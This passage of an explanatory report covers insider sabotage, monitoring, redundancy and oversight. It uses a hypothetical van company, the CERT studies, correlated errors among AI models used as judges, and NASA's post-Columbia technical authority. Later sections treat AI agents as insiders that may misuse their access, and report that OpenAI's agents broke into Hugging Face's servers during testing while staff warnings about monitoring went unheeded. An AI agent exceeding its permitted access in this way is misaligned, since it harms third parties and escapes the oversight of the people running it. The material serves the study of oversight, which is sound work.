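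The most prominent rules on insiders are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with part of the EU's AI Act. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the chapter requires signatories to address insider risks as well as cyber and physical security. The *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, lists protecting unreleased model parameters and guarding against insider threats among the appropriate measures, and adds that the right measures depend on a stated security goal.

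The code is voluntary, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks it may indicate the minimum that the world will come to expect. It improves on rules that consider only outside hackers by naming insiders as a threat. But a company could do a lot to stop employees from stealing a model and still let one person change its training data, so a regulator reading its security plan should ask about both.

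### The cost in speed

Banerjee and Aarne say that many of these measures impose "significant productivity taxes", which discourage companies from adopting them. If the van's teams make 60 changes a week and each careful review takes half an hour, the reviews take 30 hours, most of one engineer's week. Waiting for approval may slow work even more, because an engineer who has to stop for it before trying each idea can't try five in a day.

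The company can save most of this time by reserving two-person approval for changes that could reach a van. If only 12 of the 60 changes affect the main training data, a shared interface or a released model, the reviews take six hours. Engineers can run small experiments on their own copies without approval, as long as a second person approves the results before they enter the main system. Requiring a second person to approve each of the small data trials behind Olmo 3, for example, would have achieved little.

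In an emergency, such as vans failing to detect cyclists, one person should be able to restore an earlier set of components without waiting for a colleague's approval, because the company has already approved and tested that set. The log can record the decision, and someone else can review it the next morning.

Some controls also make integration harder. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the work on data filters so that no insider understands the whole process, but they acknowledge that this may produce worse filters and leave a few people with a lot of power. Dividing the work would also remove some of the conversations that reveal mismatched assumptions. For most of the van company's data, limiting people to read-only access is probably enough.

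## Monitoring staff for signs of sabotage

Controls on code, data and model weights check what people change, while an *insider-risk programme* monitors the people, so that a company can notice someone who may do harm and step in early. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that, after the alleged recording at OpenAI, researchers called for AI companies to tighten control over what their staff can access.

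Much of the official guidance is American and covers more than sabotage. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises both companies and public bodies, first issued a guide to these programmes in 2020 and revised it in September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the guide covers preventing violence as well as protecting data, and that any organisation can use it.

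### From hiring to the last day

Suppose the delivery van company has 2,000 staff and sets up a monitoring programme. It starts with *vetting*, which means checking people's identity, past jobs and perhaps criminal record before giving them access to anything sensitive. Every few months, managers carry out an *access review*, checking who has access to what and removing permissions that are no longer needed. Without these reviews, an engineer who moved from the data team to the braking team in January might still be able to edit labels in June.

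The company also sets up *activity alerts*. Software records what people do on its systems and notifies an analyst when something looks unusual, such as an engineer deleting thousands of scans at midnight. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), written for American government agencies, has a chapter on monitoring network activity. Its other chapters cover appointing a senior official, choosing the programme's staff, training employees, access to information, and analysing and responding to the programme's findings.

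Colleagues can notice things that software can't detect, so programmes encourage *referrals*. DCSA (2026), the agency that oversees security at American defence contractors, requires staff with security clearances to report adverse information that could affect a colleague's eligibility for access. The van company has no such rule and relies on voluntary reports.

Someone then has to investigate. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* describes CISA's January 2026 recommendation to use a team with several kinds of expertise. In the case of the midnight deletion, a security analyst can see that the engineer deleted the scans, but only her manager knows that he asked her to clear out duplicates before the morning's training run.

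When people leave, *departure procedures* require the company to close their accounts, change any passwords they shared and take back their keys and equipment. CISA's revised guide has new material on hostile departures. The van company will need it, because it plans to tell a whole team on the same day, at the end of spring, that it is disbanding them.

### Forty-nine known saboteurs

The best-known evidence on who commits computer sabotage comes from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which an insider mainly wanted to sabotage an American organisation or harm a particular person. The study counted former staff as insiders. It used court records, investigators' reports and interviews to trace each incident back from the damage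 to the point where the person first thought of doing it.

In one case, a system administrator at a defence manufacturer resented his shrinking role. He moved the company's production software onto a single server and bullied a colleague into handing over the only backup tapes. He also planted a *logic bomb*, hidden code that does its damage later. After the company fired him for mistreating coworkers, the logic bomb deleted the software. The company estimated the damage at over $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

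| What Keeney and colleagues found | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| A particular event or series of events set off the attack | 92% |
| The insider held a grievance | 85% |
| Revenge was at least part of the motive | 84% |
| Someone had noticed worrying or inappropriate behaviour beforehand | 80% |
| The insider had already left the organisation | 59% |
| Other people knew something about the plans or activities | 31% |

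The most common trigger was losing the job, at 47%. A dispute with a current or former employer accounted for 20%, and a demotion or transfer for 13%.

These findings support careful departure procedures more than anything else. In 26% of the cases, people could attack after leaving because their employer had not disabled their access. One organisation closed a fired administrator's account but forgot his remote connection and did not change the main system password. He disabled the system for three days. Among 26 cases with information on shared passwords, 65% of the organisations had not changed them when the person left. Companies can fix these lapses cheaply and without judging anyone's character.

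Closing accounts is not always enough. In another 31% of cases, the employer had closed them and the person attacked anyway. One man had reported a security weakness to his managers, who never fixed it. He used it against them after they fired him.

The case for vetting is weaker. Only 30% of the saboteurs had an arrest record, so a criminal-record check would have turned up nothing on most of them. Referrals might have prevented some attacks, but coworkers knew something about the insider's plans or activities in only about a fifth of the cases. Many more people had noticed problems such as lateness, arguments with colleagues or poor work, but these are also common among people who never sabotage anything.

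Keeney and colleagues found their cases in news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, so they studied only detected sabotage, and they warn that other cases may differ. A popular engineer who quietly spoils a dataset may never come under suspicion the way a fired administrator who has quarrelled with everyone would. The true share of saboteurs who worry their colleagues beforehand could therefore be well below 80%. A later CERT project by Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) analysed slightly more sabotage cases, 54 from a set of 150 insider computer crimes, but it also lacked undetected cases.

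The motives also differ, since most of these insiders acted after losing something, while people in the contest model sabotage a rival when they can still win. After someone else got the promotion he wanted, one city employee deleted files from his own and a colleague's computers the day before the new finance director started. A Team A engineer who deletes cyclists from Team B's data before the trial may be cheerful, ambitious and on good terms with his boss, so a programme that looks for grudges could easily miss him. Tian, the ByteDance intern, is more like the earlier insiders, given his reported grievance over resources.

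People outside the security staff, such as customers and supervisors, detected 71% of the incidents, usually because data looked wrong or a system stopped working. System logs then helped identify the culprit in 70% of cases, even though three-quarters of the insiders had tried to hide their identity or actions. This is encouraging for a company that keeps good logs, but a detector that is slightly worse than it should be is much harder to notice than a deleted billing system.

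### Why most alerts are false

Suppose one of the van company's 2,000 staff is a saboteur. Its monitoring software has a 90% chance of flagging that person, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteur | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Innocent staff | 20 | 1,979 | 1,999 |
| Everyone | 20.9 | 1,979.1 | 2,000 |

The software flags about 21 people, and the chance that each is guilty is 0.9 ÷ 20.9, or about 4%. Most alarms are false because hardly anyone is guilty. This is the *base-rate problem*, which also affects the scanner for backdoored models.

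Even if the software caught every saboteur, the chance that a flagged person was guilty would rise only to about 5%. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would instead raise it to 31%. Repeating the search flags more innocent people. If the company runs it every month and the false alarms fall at random, it will flag about 227 innocent people at least once in a year.

The example's error rates are also optimistic, because saboteurs use the same accounts and files as everyone else. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Mika Aalto, who runs a security-training company, describes harmful insiders as "needles in boxes of needles". Aalto sells an alternative to surveillance, but the arithmetic in the example supports his point.

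The same problem affects the warning signs from the CERT study. Suppose a fifth of the innocent staff, about 400 people, have a grievance. Even if 85% of saboteurs have one too, an employee with a grievance has only about a 1 in 470 chance of being the saboteur. A manager who reads that 85% of saboteurs had a grievance could easily take it to mean that an employee with a grievance is probably a saboteur.

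An alert raises the chance of guilt from 1 in 2,000 to 4%, which makes it worth checking but is a very poor reason to suspend someone. The analyst should first compare the training data with an earlier version and check who approved the change. If the deleted scans were duplicates, the matter can end there without anyone questioning the engineer or telling her colleagues.

A second piece of evidence can make it much clearer who is guilty if it is independent of the first. Suppose the company runs another check, with the same error rates, on the 21 people. On average, it flags 0.81 saboteurs and 0.2 innocent people, so someone who fails both checks is about 80% likely to be guilty. But requiring both flags raises the saboteur's chance of escaping to 19%. The calculation also assumes that the checks fail for different reasons. An engineer rushing to meet a deadline may work at midnight and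 copy an unusual amount of data, and counting these as two separate signs would make her look much guiltier than she is.

The company can also reduce false alarms by monitoring fewer behaviors. Many innocent people work at odd hours, but very few are likely to delete scans from the main training data without two-person approval. An alert for only such deletions would flag fewer people, and most of them would be worth talking to even if they had made an honest mistake.

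Referrals need similar care when teams are competing. If Team A reports a Team B engineer just before the trial and the company suspends her, Team A gains even if the report was false, so a false referral can itself be sabotage. The person who handles the referral should therefore belong to neither team and should ask whoever made it what they saw her do, since a general feeling that she is difficult is not evidence. No one should treat an open objection to a release as a warning sign.

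### How staff respond to surveillance

Monitoring may also encourage some of the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. For *Stripped of agency* (2023), Thiel, Bonner and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those whose employers monitored them were more likely to break rules, for example by stealing equipment or deliberately working slowly. The survey alone can't show which came first, since companies may monitor people more closely where rule-breaking is already common. The researchers therefore gave another 200 employees a set of tasks, told half of them that they were being watched, and gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. Those told they were being watched cheated more.

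*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022), a summary of the research for managers, attributes the increase in rule-breaking to a weaker sense of responsibility. When people know someone else is checking their conduct, they feel less need to check it themselves.

Thiel told Brink News that the correlation between monitoring and misconduct was strong, but research as a whole suggests a weaker one. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples of workers and found a correlation of only 0.09 between electronic monitoring and harmful behaviour at work, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in monitoring would account for less than 1% of the differences in behaviour. Monitoring was also associated with slightly more stress (0.11) and slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10), and had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01).

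Most of the misconduct in this research is also much milder than tampering with a safety-critical system. Thiel's definition ranges from sabotage and theft to arriving late. Someone who takes longer breaks because her employer tracks her keystrokes is very unlikely to corrupt a colleague's data, so these results don't show that monitoring leads employees to commit sabotage.

The damage to trust could matter more for integration. People who fear that their employer is reading their messages, as some staff at Uber's self-driving unit did, may avoid asking other teams awkward questions in writing. None of the monitoring studies above measured this effect, though it fits the research on distrust between colleagues.

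Supporters of monitoring reply that it works better when it is open and fair, and the evidence partly supports them. In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Thiel's group report that people who thought their employer treated them fairly were less likely to lose their sense of responsibility. Advisory Board (2022) repeats the group's advice that employers should tell employees what data they will collect and how they will use it. Ravid and colleagues (2023), who combined 94 samples, found that workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive, but that stress increased either way.

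Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* describes a 2017 study by Holt, Lang and Sutton in which people judged companies with heavy monitoring less ethical and were less willing to work for them. Giving the usual justifications did not change how ethical they thought the companies were for the better. The study concerned potential applicants rather than employees, but it suggests that explaining a very intrusive system won't make it acceptable. Collecting less information probably helps more than explaining why it is collected.

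The van company could apply the same rules to both teams and their managers, publish a list of what it records, and promise not to use those records in pay reviews or in choosing a detector. Anyone under suspicion should have a chance to explain before the company acts, unless waiting would put people in danger.

The company could also deal with grievances directly. Keeney and colleagues recommend formal complaint procedures and a standard way of supporting everyone who has had bad news at work, so that nobody feels singled out as a suspect. This seems a better use of the company's time than searching everyone's activity for signs of resentment, because the company already knows which engineers will have a grievance at the end of spring.

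### AI agents as insiders

Companies and governments also give access to AI *agents*, models that carry out tasks by themselves. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) propose that the American government treat models in sensitive work as insiders. They argue that anything with authorised access and the ability to do harm is an insider, with or without malice, but that many existing rules refer to "a person" and may not cover a model. CISA's revised guide doesn't fill this gap, as SecureWorld reports that its material on AI concerns people using AI to deceive employees. Restricted access, activity logs and rapid removal of permissions carry over easily from human programmes. Instead of vetting a model, developers have to test whether it misuses its access in a realistic version of its job. Pistillo and colleagues accept that bad behaviour in such tests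 does not prove that a model will behave the same way in real use. Most of the warning signs from the CERT study don't carry over, because a model has no arrest record, career or former colleagues. Nor can the threat of prison deter it. But a company can record everything an agent does without making it resentful, and can repeat the same test thousands of times. Copies of one model share its faults, though, so a thousand agents could misuse their access for the same reason, which is very unlikely with a thousand employees.

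## When rival teams make a system safer

Copies of one AI model share their faults, and engineers who trained together and work in one room probably share some of theirs. This is a good reason to have rival teams. Team A may notice faults in Team B's detector that Team B's engineers have stopped seeing, and it has a strong reason to look. The van company could also keep both detectors instead of scrapping one, so that the scanner might detect a cyclist whom the cameras miss. Engineers call this *redundancy*, giving the same job to more than one component. Uber gave up a backup of this kind when it switched off Volvo's braking system.

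### Two detectors that each fail once in a thousand

Suppose each detector misses one cyclist in 1,000, and the van brakes if either one reports a cyclist. It then fails to brake only if both miss the same person. If the misses are independent, so that a miss by one detector tells you nothing about the other, then

chance that both fail = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or once in a million.

But both teams use the same labels, and a bad batch of dusk scans could make both detectors miss the same cyclist. This would be a *common-cause failure*, in which several supposedly independent components fail for one shared reason. Let *p* be the chance that one detector fails, and β the share of its failures that have a common cause. Then

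chance that both fail = β·p + ((1 − β)·p)²

The first term is the probability that a shared cause defeats both detectors at once. The second is the probability that each detector fails for its own reason at the same moment. If 10% of failures have a shared cause, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081, so both detectors fail about once in 10,000 uses. That is about a hundred times the rate obtained by multiplying the two detectors' failure rates.

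| Share of failures with a common cause | Two detectors fail together | Three detectors fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 1,000,000 | Once in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | Once in 91,000 | Once in 100,000 |
| 10% | Once in 9,900 | Once in 10,000 |

The last column is based on the assumption that a common cause makes all three detectors fail. If that is true, a third detector is almost worthless once 10% of failures are shared, and the company would do better to spend the money on a second set of labels.

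Redundancy can also increase false alarms. A van that brakes when either detector reports a cyclist will brake for both detectors' false alarms, and Uber's engineers gave false alarms as their reason for restricting their own brakes.

It is very hard to prove by testing that two components fail independently. Showing with 95% confidence that a pair fails together less than once in a million uses takes about three million tests without a joint failure. Aviation regulators ask for critical systems to fail less than once in a billion hours, and showing this with the same confidence would take about 340,000 years of failure-free testing on one machine. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such levels, and that the other arguments for independence are too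 weak to treat it as an axiom.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

It is reasonable to assume that machine parts wear out independently, because rust in one pump doesn't cause rust in another. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA study, cautions that this reasoning doesn't apply directly to software design faults. Two copies of a program contain the same faults, so engineers proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate people write N versions of a program and the versions vote on each answer.

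In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already gone through several million tests.

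Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If each program had failed just as often but independently of the others, there would have been only about 127 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, but the results can differ when a computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults turned up at both universities, 3,000 miles apart. The researchers thought some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

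Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for this problem. The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Still, Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment, arguing that the student programmers had followed no proper development method, that 200 test cases were too few and that the problem was too small. Avizienis thought a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults.

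Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the students had tested their programs before the 200 cases, and that the programs failed less often than any for which the UCLA group had published failure rates. They also said that their critics had counted identical faults but never tested whether failures coincided more often than by chance. This is one side's account of a bitter dispute, but it includes strong evidence from a later NASA experiment with 20 programs. That experiment also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently, and one of the critics had taken part in it.

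Separate versions were still useful. According to the reply, the average program failed in 0.07% of cases, while groups of three that voted failed in 0.004%, about 17 times less often. Based on the failure counts in the original paper, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold if the failures had been independent.

The dispute also revealed a conflict between redundancy and integration. Versions can vote only if their outputs are comparable, so somebody has to specify them in advance. In one UCLA experiment the programs also compared intermediate results, and the researchers acknowledged that this restricted the programmers' choices. The van's two detectors likewise have to measure distance from the same point. But everything else the teams share, such as labels or a training method, gives the detectors another way to fail together.

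### Different AI models, similar mistakes

AI has made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the anti-missile specification to AI agents from several companies and had them write the program in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the agents had made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them.

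Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. One program caused more than half of all the failures, so much of this reduction probably came from outvoting it. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of work, with 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of that potential gain.

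The overlap extends beyond programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which may explain part of this. More worryingly for anyone who wants a second opinion, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

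Companies often use one AI model to judge another's work. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much several such judges are worth with the formula

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

where *n* is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, and each was right more than 90% of the time on the main test. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three carried the evidence of 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. The correlation barely changed when the researchers adjusted for how hard each question was for a group of weaker models.

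Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel more independent but doesn't always make it more accurate. A mixed panel of eleven judges was equivalent to about 3.8 independent ones. On the main test, its majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% that the three strong models scored on their own. On a second test, where the strong models did much worse, the mixed panel was more accurate.

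A vote can also reject a correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the best single model answered 90.5% of questions correctly, compared with 84.3% for a vote among 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. In medicine, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that when groups of three models made high-risk errors, many of those errors were unanimous, so a hospital that relied on disagreement as a warning would have missed them.

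Adding models can't help with questions that every model gets wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 that no model solved. That is 5.2%, more than twice the share predicted from correlations between pairs of models. A few errors in the answer key would noticeably change such a small number, but the result suggests that comparing models two at a time can miss a weakness they all share.

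How closely two models' errors match depends heavily on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between Claude's and Gemini's errors in forecasting events, whereas human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which covered 62 other tasks, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. A company that wants one model to check another should measure how often both miss the same faults planted in its own work, because buying models from different suppliers is little guarantee that they will make different errors.

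### Rival weapons laboratories

The United States has had two laboratories for designing nuclear weapons since 1952, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California. During the Cold War their teams competed formally to design warheads, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). (The NNSA is the government agency that oversees the laboratories.) A third laboratory, Sandia, had a separate branch supporting each side. Nuclear tests then showed whether the designs worked, regardless of any lobbying for them.

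The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. The National Academies describe a nuclear test as in some sense the ultimate "peer review" of a design, and say that without tests, the two weapons laboratories had to rely much more on expert review, both within each laboratory and between them.

Several features of the arrangement make a reviewer's opinion useful. People at the other laboratory have the skills to design the same kind of weapon, so they can spot mistakes that a general inspector would miss. They didn't choose the design, and their laboratory's reputation doesn't depend on it. They can also be honest about their own work, because both laboratories stayed open whichever one won a competition. Team A and Team B have the necessary skills too, but they lack that security because only one of them will remain after the spring.

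The lack of full tests weakens the review, because two groups of experts who disagree may have no way to find out who is right. If they agree, they may share a mistaken assumption, as the students did about cosines. Reviewers may also go easy on people who will soon review their work, or use the review to retaliate for old grievances. The National Academies' study examined both the quality of review and the incentives to do it well.

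Reviewers can also lose their skill. Tabirian (2016), in *Committee*, a trade newsletter report, said that design competition at the laboratories was not adequate to maintain design and production skills. Someone who has only reviewed designs may not know where designers usually go wrong. If an AI company merges two model teams and keeps a few people from one as reviewers, it could face the same problem within a few years, because those reviewers would no longer be training models.

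### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the facilities less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists the three ways in which Sagan thought extra guards could do harm:

- *Common-mode error*: one guard can defeat the protection that all the others provide, for example by helping the attackers.
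- *Social shirking*: each guard is less careful because the others are also watching.
- *Overcompensation*: managers feel safer and take bigger risks.

The first of these is a matter of arithmetic. If each person has a 0.1% chance of being a saboteur, then

chance of at least one saboteur = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is about 5% among 50 people and 18% among 200. Real saboteurs may be much rarer. At one in 100,000, the chance among 200 people would be only 0.2%.

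Extra reviewers also catch errors, so a company has to weigh that benefit against the added risk of sabotage. Suppose the van's training data has a 10% chance of containing a serious accidental error, and each reviewer independently spots half of such errors. Suppose also that each reviewer can alter the data, and that a saboteur would always succeed.

| Reviewers | Honest error gets through | At least one saboteur | Rough total risk |
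|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 0.10% | 5.10% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 0.30% | 1.55% |
| 7 | 0.08% | 0.70% | 0.78% |
| 20 | 0.00% | 1.98% | 1.98% |

The total is lowest with six reviewers. Each reviewer after the sixth adds more danger than protection, though even twenty are much better than one. Bunn makes a similar point in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. He says Sagan's argument is a reason to think carefully about the size of a guard force, but does not show that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

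Sagan's argument about insiders applies when one extra person can do serious damage alone. If the van company gives its reviewers read-only access, they can still find errors but can't corrupt the data, which removes most of the risk in the saboteur column. Two-person approval also helps. The chance that a group of 200 people includes at least two saboteurs is about 1.7%, and those two would also have to find each other and approve the same change.

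These controls do not prevent shirking. The table's figures hold only if the twentieth reviewer works as hard as the first, but someone who knows that 19 colleagues have already approved the data will probably skim it. The controls also do not prevent overcompensation, which resembles Uber's reliance on an alert operator. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation of a simple security system supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it occurs. Bunn adds that some interviews with guards suggest that extra security measures after 2001 had harmful effects at some American nuclear plants, such as making guards feel less valued.

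### Which rivalries are worth keeping

Rivalry between the detector teams is most useful if their detectors fail for different reasons. The company should give each team its own labellers and let the teams share little beyond the interface with the braking software. It can then drive both detectors past the same few thousand cyclists and count how many both miss. If that number is close to the number each detector misses by itself, the second detector adds little protection.

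Engineers also need to know that they will keep their jobs if their team loses. Otherwise, they put their jobs at risk whenever they admit to a fault. Besides promising the losing engineers new positions, the company could pay each team for the faults it finds in the other's detector. These payments would also give each team a reason to plant faults, so they are safe only if each team has read-only access to the other's work.

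When the teams disagree about a fault, they need a test that neither of them controls. For the van company, a track trial at dusk with a dummy cyclist would be enough. The weapons laboratories have had no equivalent since the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992.

Finally, the teams have to report faults while there is still time to fix them. If Team A finds in February that the scanner misses cyclists at dusk but doesn't report it until the trial in May, the company still learns about the fault, but Team B loses three months it could have spent fixing it. The company can require each team to report a fault within a week of finding it, and pay nothing for late reports.

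## Who decides, who may object and who checks from outside

Reporting a fault in time helps only if someone has the authority to act on it. Suppose Team A tells the van company in February that the scanner misses cyclists at dusk. Team B disputes the test, the braking engineers say it isn't their problem, and the head of the programme has promised a customer vans by June. If nobody has settled in advance who decides what to do, the most senior or most stubborn person will probably make the decision.

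### Four jobs to fill before the argument starts

| Job | Who does it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Interface owner | One named engineer for each interface | Refuse a change until the teams on both sides agree to it |
| Head of the programme | One person accountable for the whole van | Move money, people and deadlines between components |
| Whole-system testers | A small team that built none of the components | Fail the complete van even if every component passed |
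| Technical authority | A senior engineer outside the programme | Keep the vans off the road |

The owner of the interface between the detectors and the brakes would keep a short written agreement stating the point from which both detectors measure distance, what counts as a cyclist and how quickly each result must arrive. Volvo and Uber knew that their braking systems clashed but made them work together only after Elaine Herzberg's death. An interface owner would at least have been responsible for requesting the fix.

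The testers should write down the pass mark before they see any results, because people under pressure can usually find a reason to discount a narrow failure. They should also run the test at dusk, with both detectors connected to the brakes.

The head of the programme legitimately has to weigh safety against cost and the June deadline. But if she also decides how much risk is acceptable, other people may not find out that she gave up safety to save money or time. The technical authority therefore has to be a different person.

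A check just before an AI system's release can come too late. In July 2026, while OpenAI was still testing its agents, they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Someone who could block only releases could not have stopped those tests.

### What NASA built after Columbia

The idea of a technical authority owes much to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. About 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003, insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit its left wing. The shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

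The foam was partly an integration problem. One project managed the tank and another the orbiter, which carried the crew. The board told NASA to reorganise the shuttle's integration office so it could integrate every part, including the orbiter.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers made three requests for pictures of the wing. Managers did not pursue them, partly because the requests had not come through the proper channels. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, as some people at NASA later felt they had to with Starliner. One of the Columbia engineers, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email calling the decision not to seek the pictures wrong and bordering on irresponsible. He never sent it because he did not want to bypass the chain of command.

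The board recommended an independent authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every *waiver*, or permission to fly without meeting a requirement. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would not be responsible for schedule or cost. The shuttle programme had been approving its own waivers and paying for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it.

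NASA set up an engineering and safety centre in 2003 to run its own tests on disputed problems. NASA then gave senior specialists the power to approve or refuse waivers in their fields. From 2006 it moved to a broader system in which separate engineering, safety and medical authorities follow each project without reporting to its manager. Under NASA's rules, a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or file a formal dissent, which can go as high as NASA's administrator.

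The arrangement had an early trial in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely in July, though one safe flight does not prove that Griffin was right. He knew exactly what he was overruling and took responsibility for it in public. The case also shows that the authority could stop a project manager but not the head of the agency.

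An outside group that checked NASA's progress in 2005 accepted its plan for the authority, though seven members separately criticised the agency's leadership. The same year, Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated how the authority might develop. It kept risk under control for a long time in about three-quarters of their runs, but in the rest it worked at first and then collapsed. The simulation can't show how likely either outcome was at NASA.

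NASA had technical authorities for Starliner too, yet one official saw no clear way for the teams to settle a dispute. An organization that creates such a post also has to make sure that everyone in a dispute, including a contractor's staff, knows who holds it and when that person's decision is final.

### How an objection gets lost

Suppose a warning in the van company has to pass through four managers, and each passes on 80% of those that reach them. The chance that it gets to the top is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If engineers can also write to the technical authority, who takes up 70% of what arrives, the chance that at least one route works is

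1 − (0.59 × 0.3) ≈ 82%

provided that the two routes fail independently. But both depend on the engineer speaking up in the first place. If half of all worried engineers keep quiet, the figure drops back to 41%.

A warning can also fail after it reaches top executives. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported in the New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack. The employees worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time.

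The reporters saw the messages, which is good evidence that the exchange took place. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. A spokesman told the Times that OpenAI took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

Better monitoring might have helped. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in October that its new monitors, run on a replay of the Hugging Face incident, flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. But OpenAI was testing a new system on an incident it had already studied, as Uber did when it reran the Tempe crash. The result also doesn't show that the monitoring the two employees wanted would have worked as well.

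Employees told Frenkel and colleagues that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security. A company's president also has to think about release dates, which can conflict with security. The Columbia board had tried to avoid this conflict by giving the authority no responsibility for schedules.

Long-running complaints about lax security at OpenAI had reached its leaders and board before ChatGPT came out in 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. One source said that in August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers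 onto security work, which suggests that managers responded more to the attack than to the warnings.

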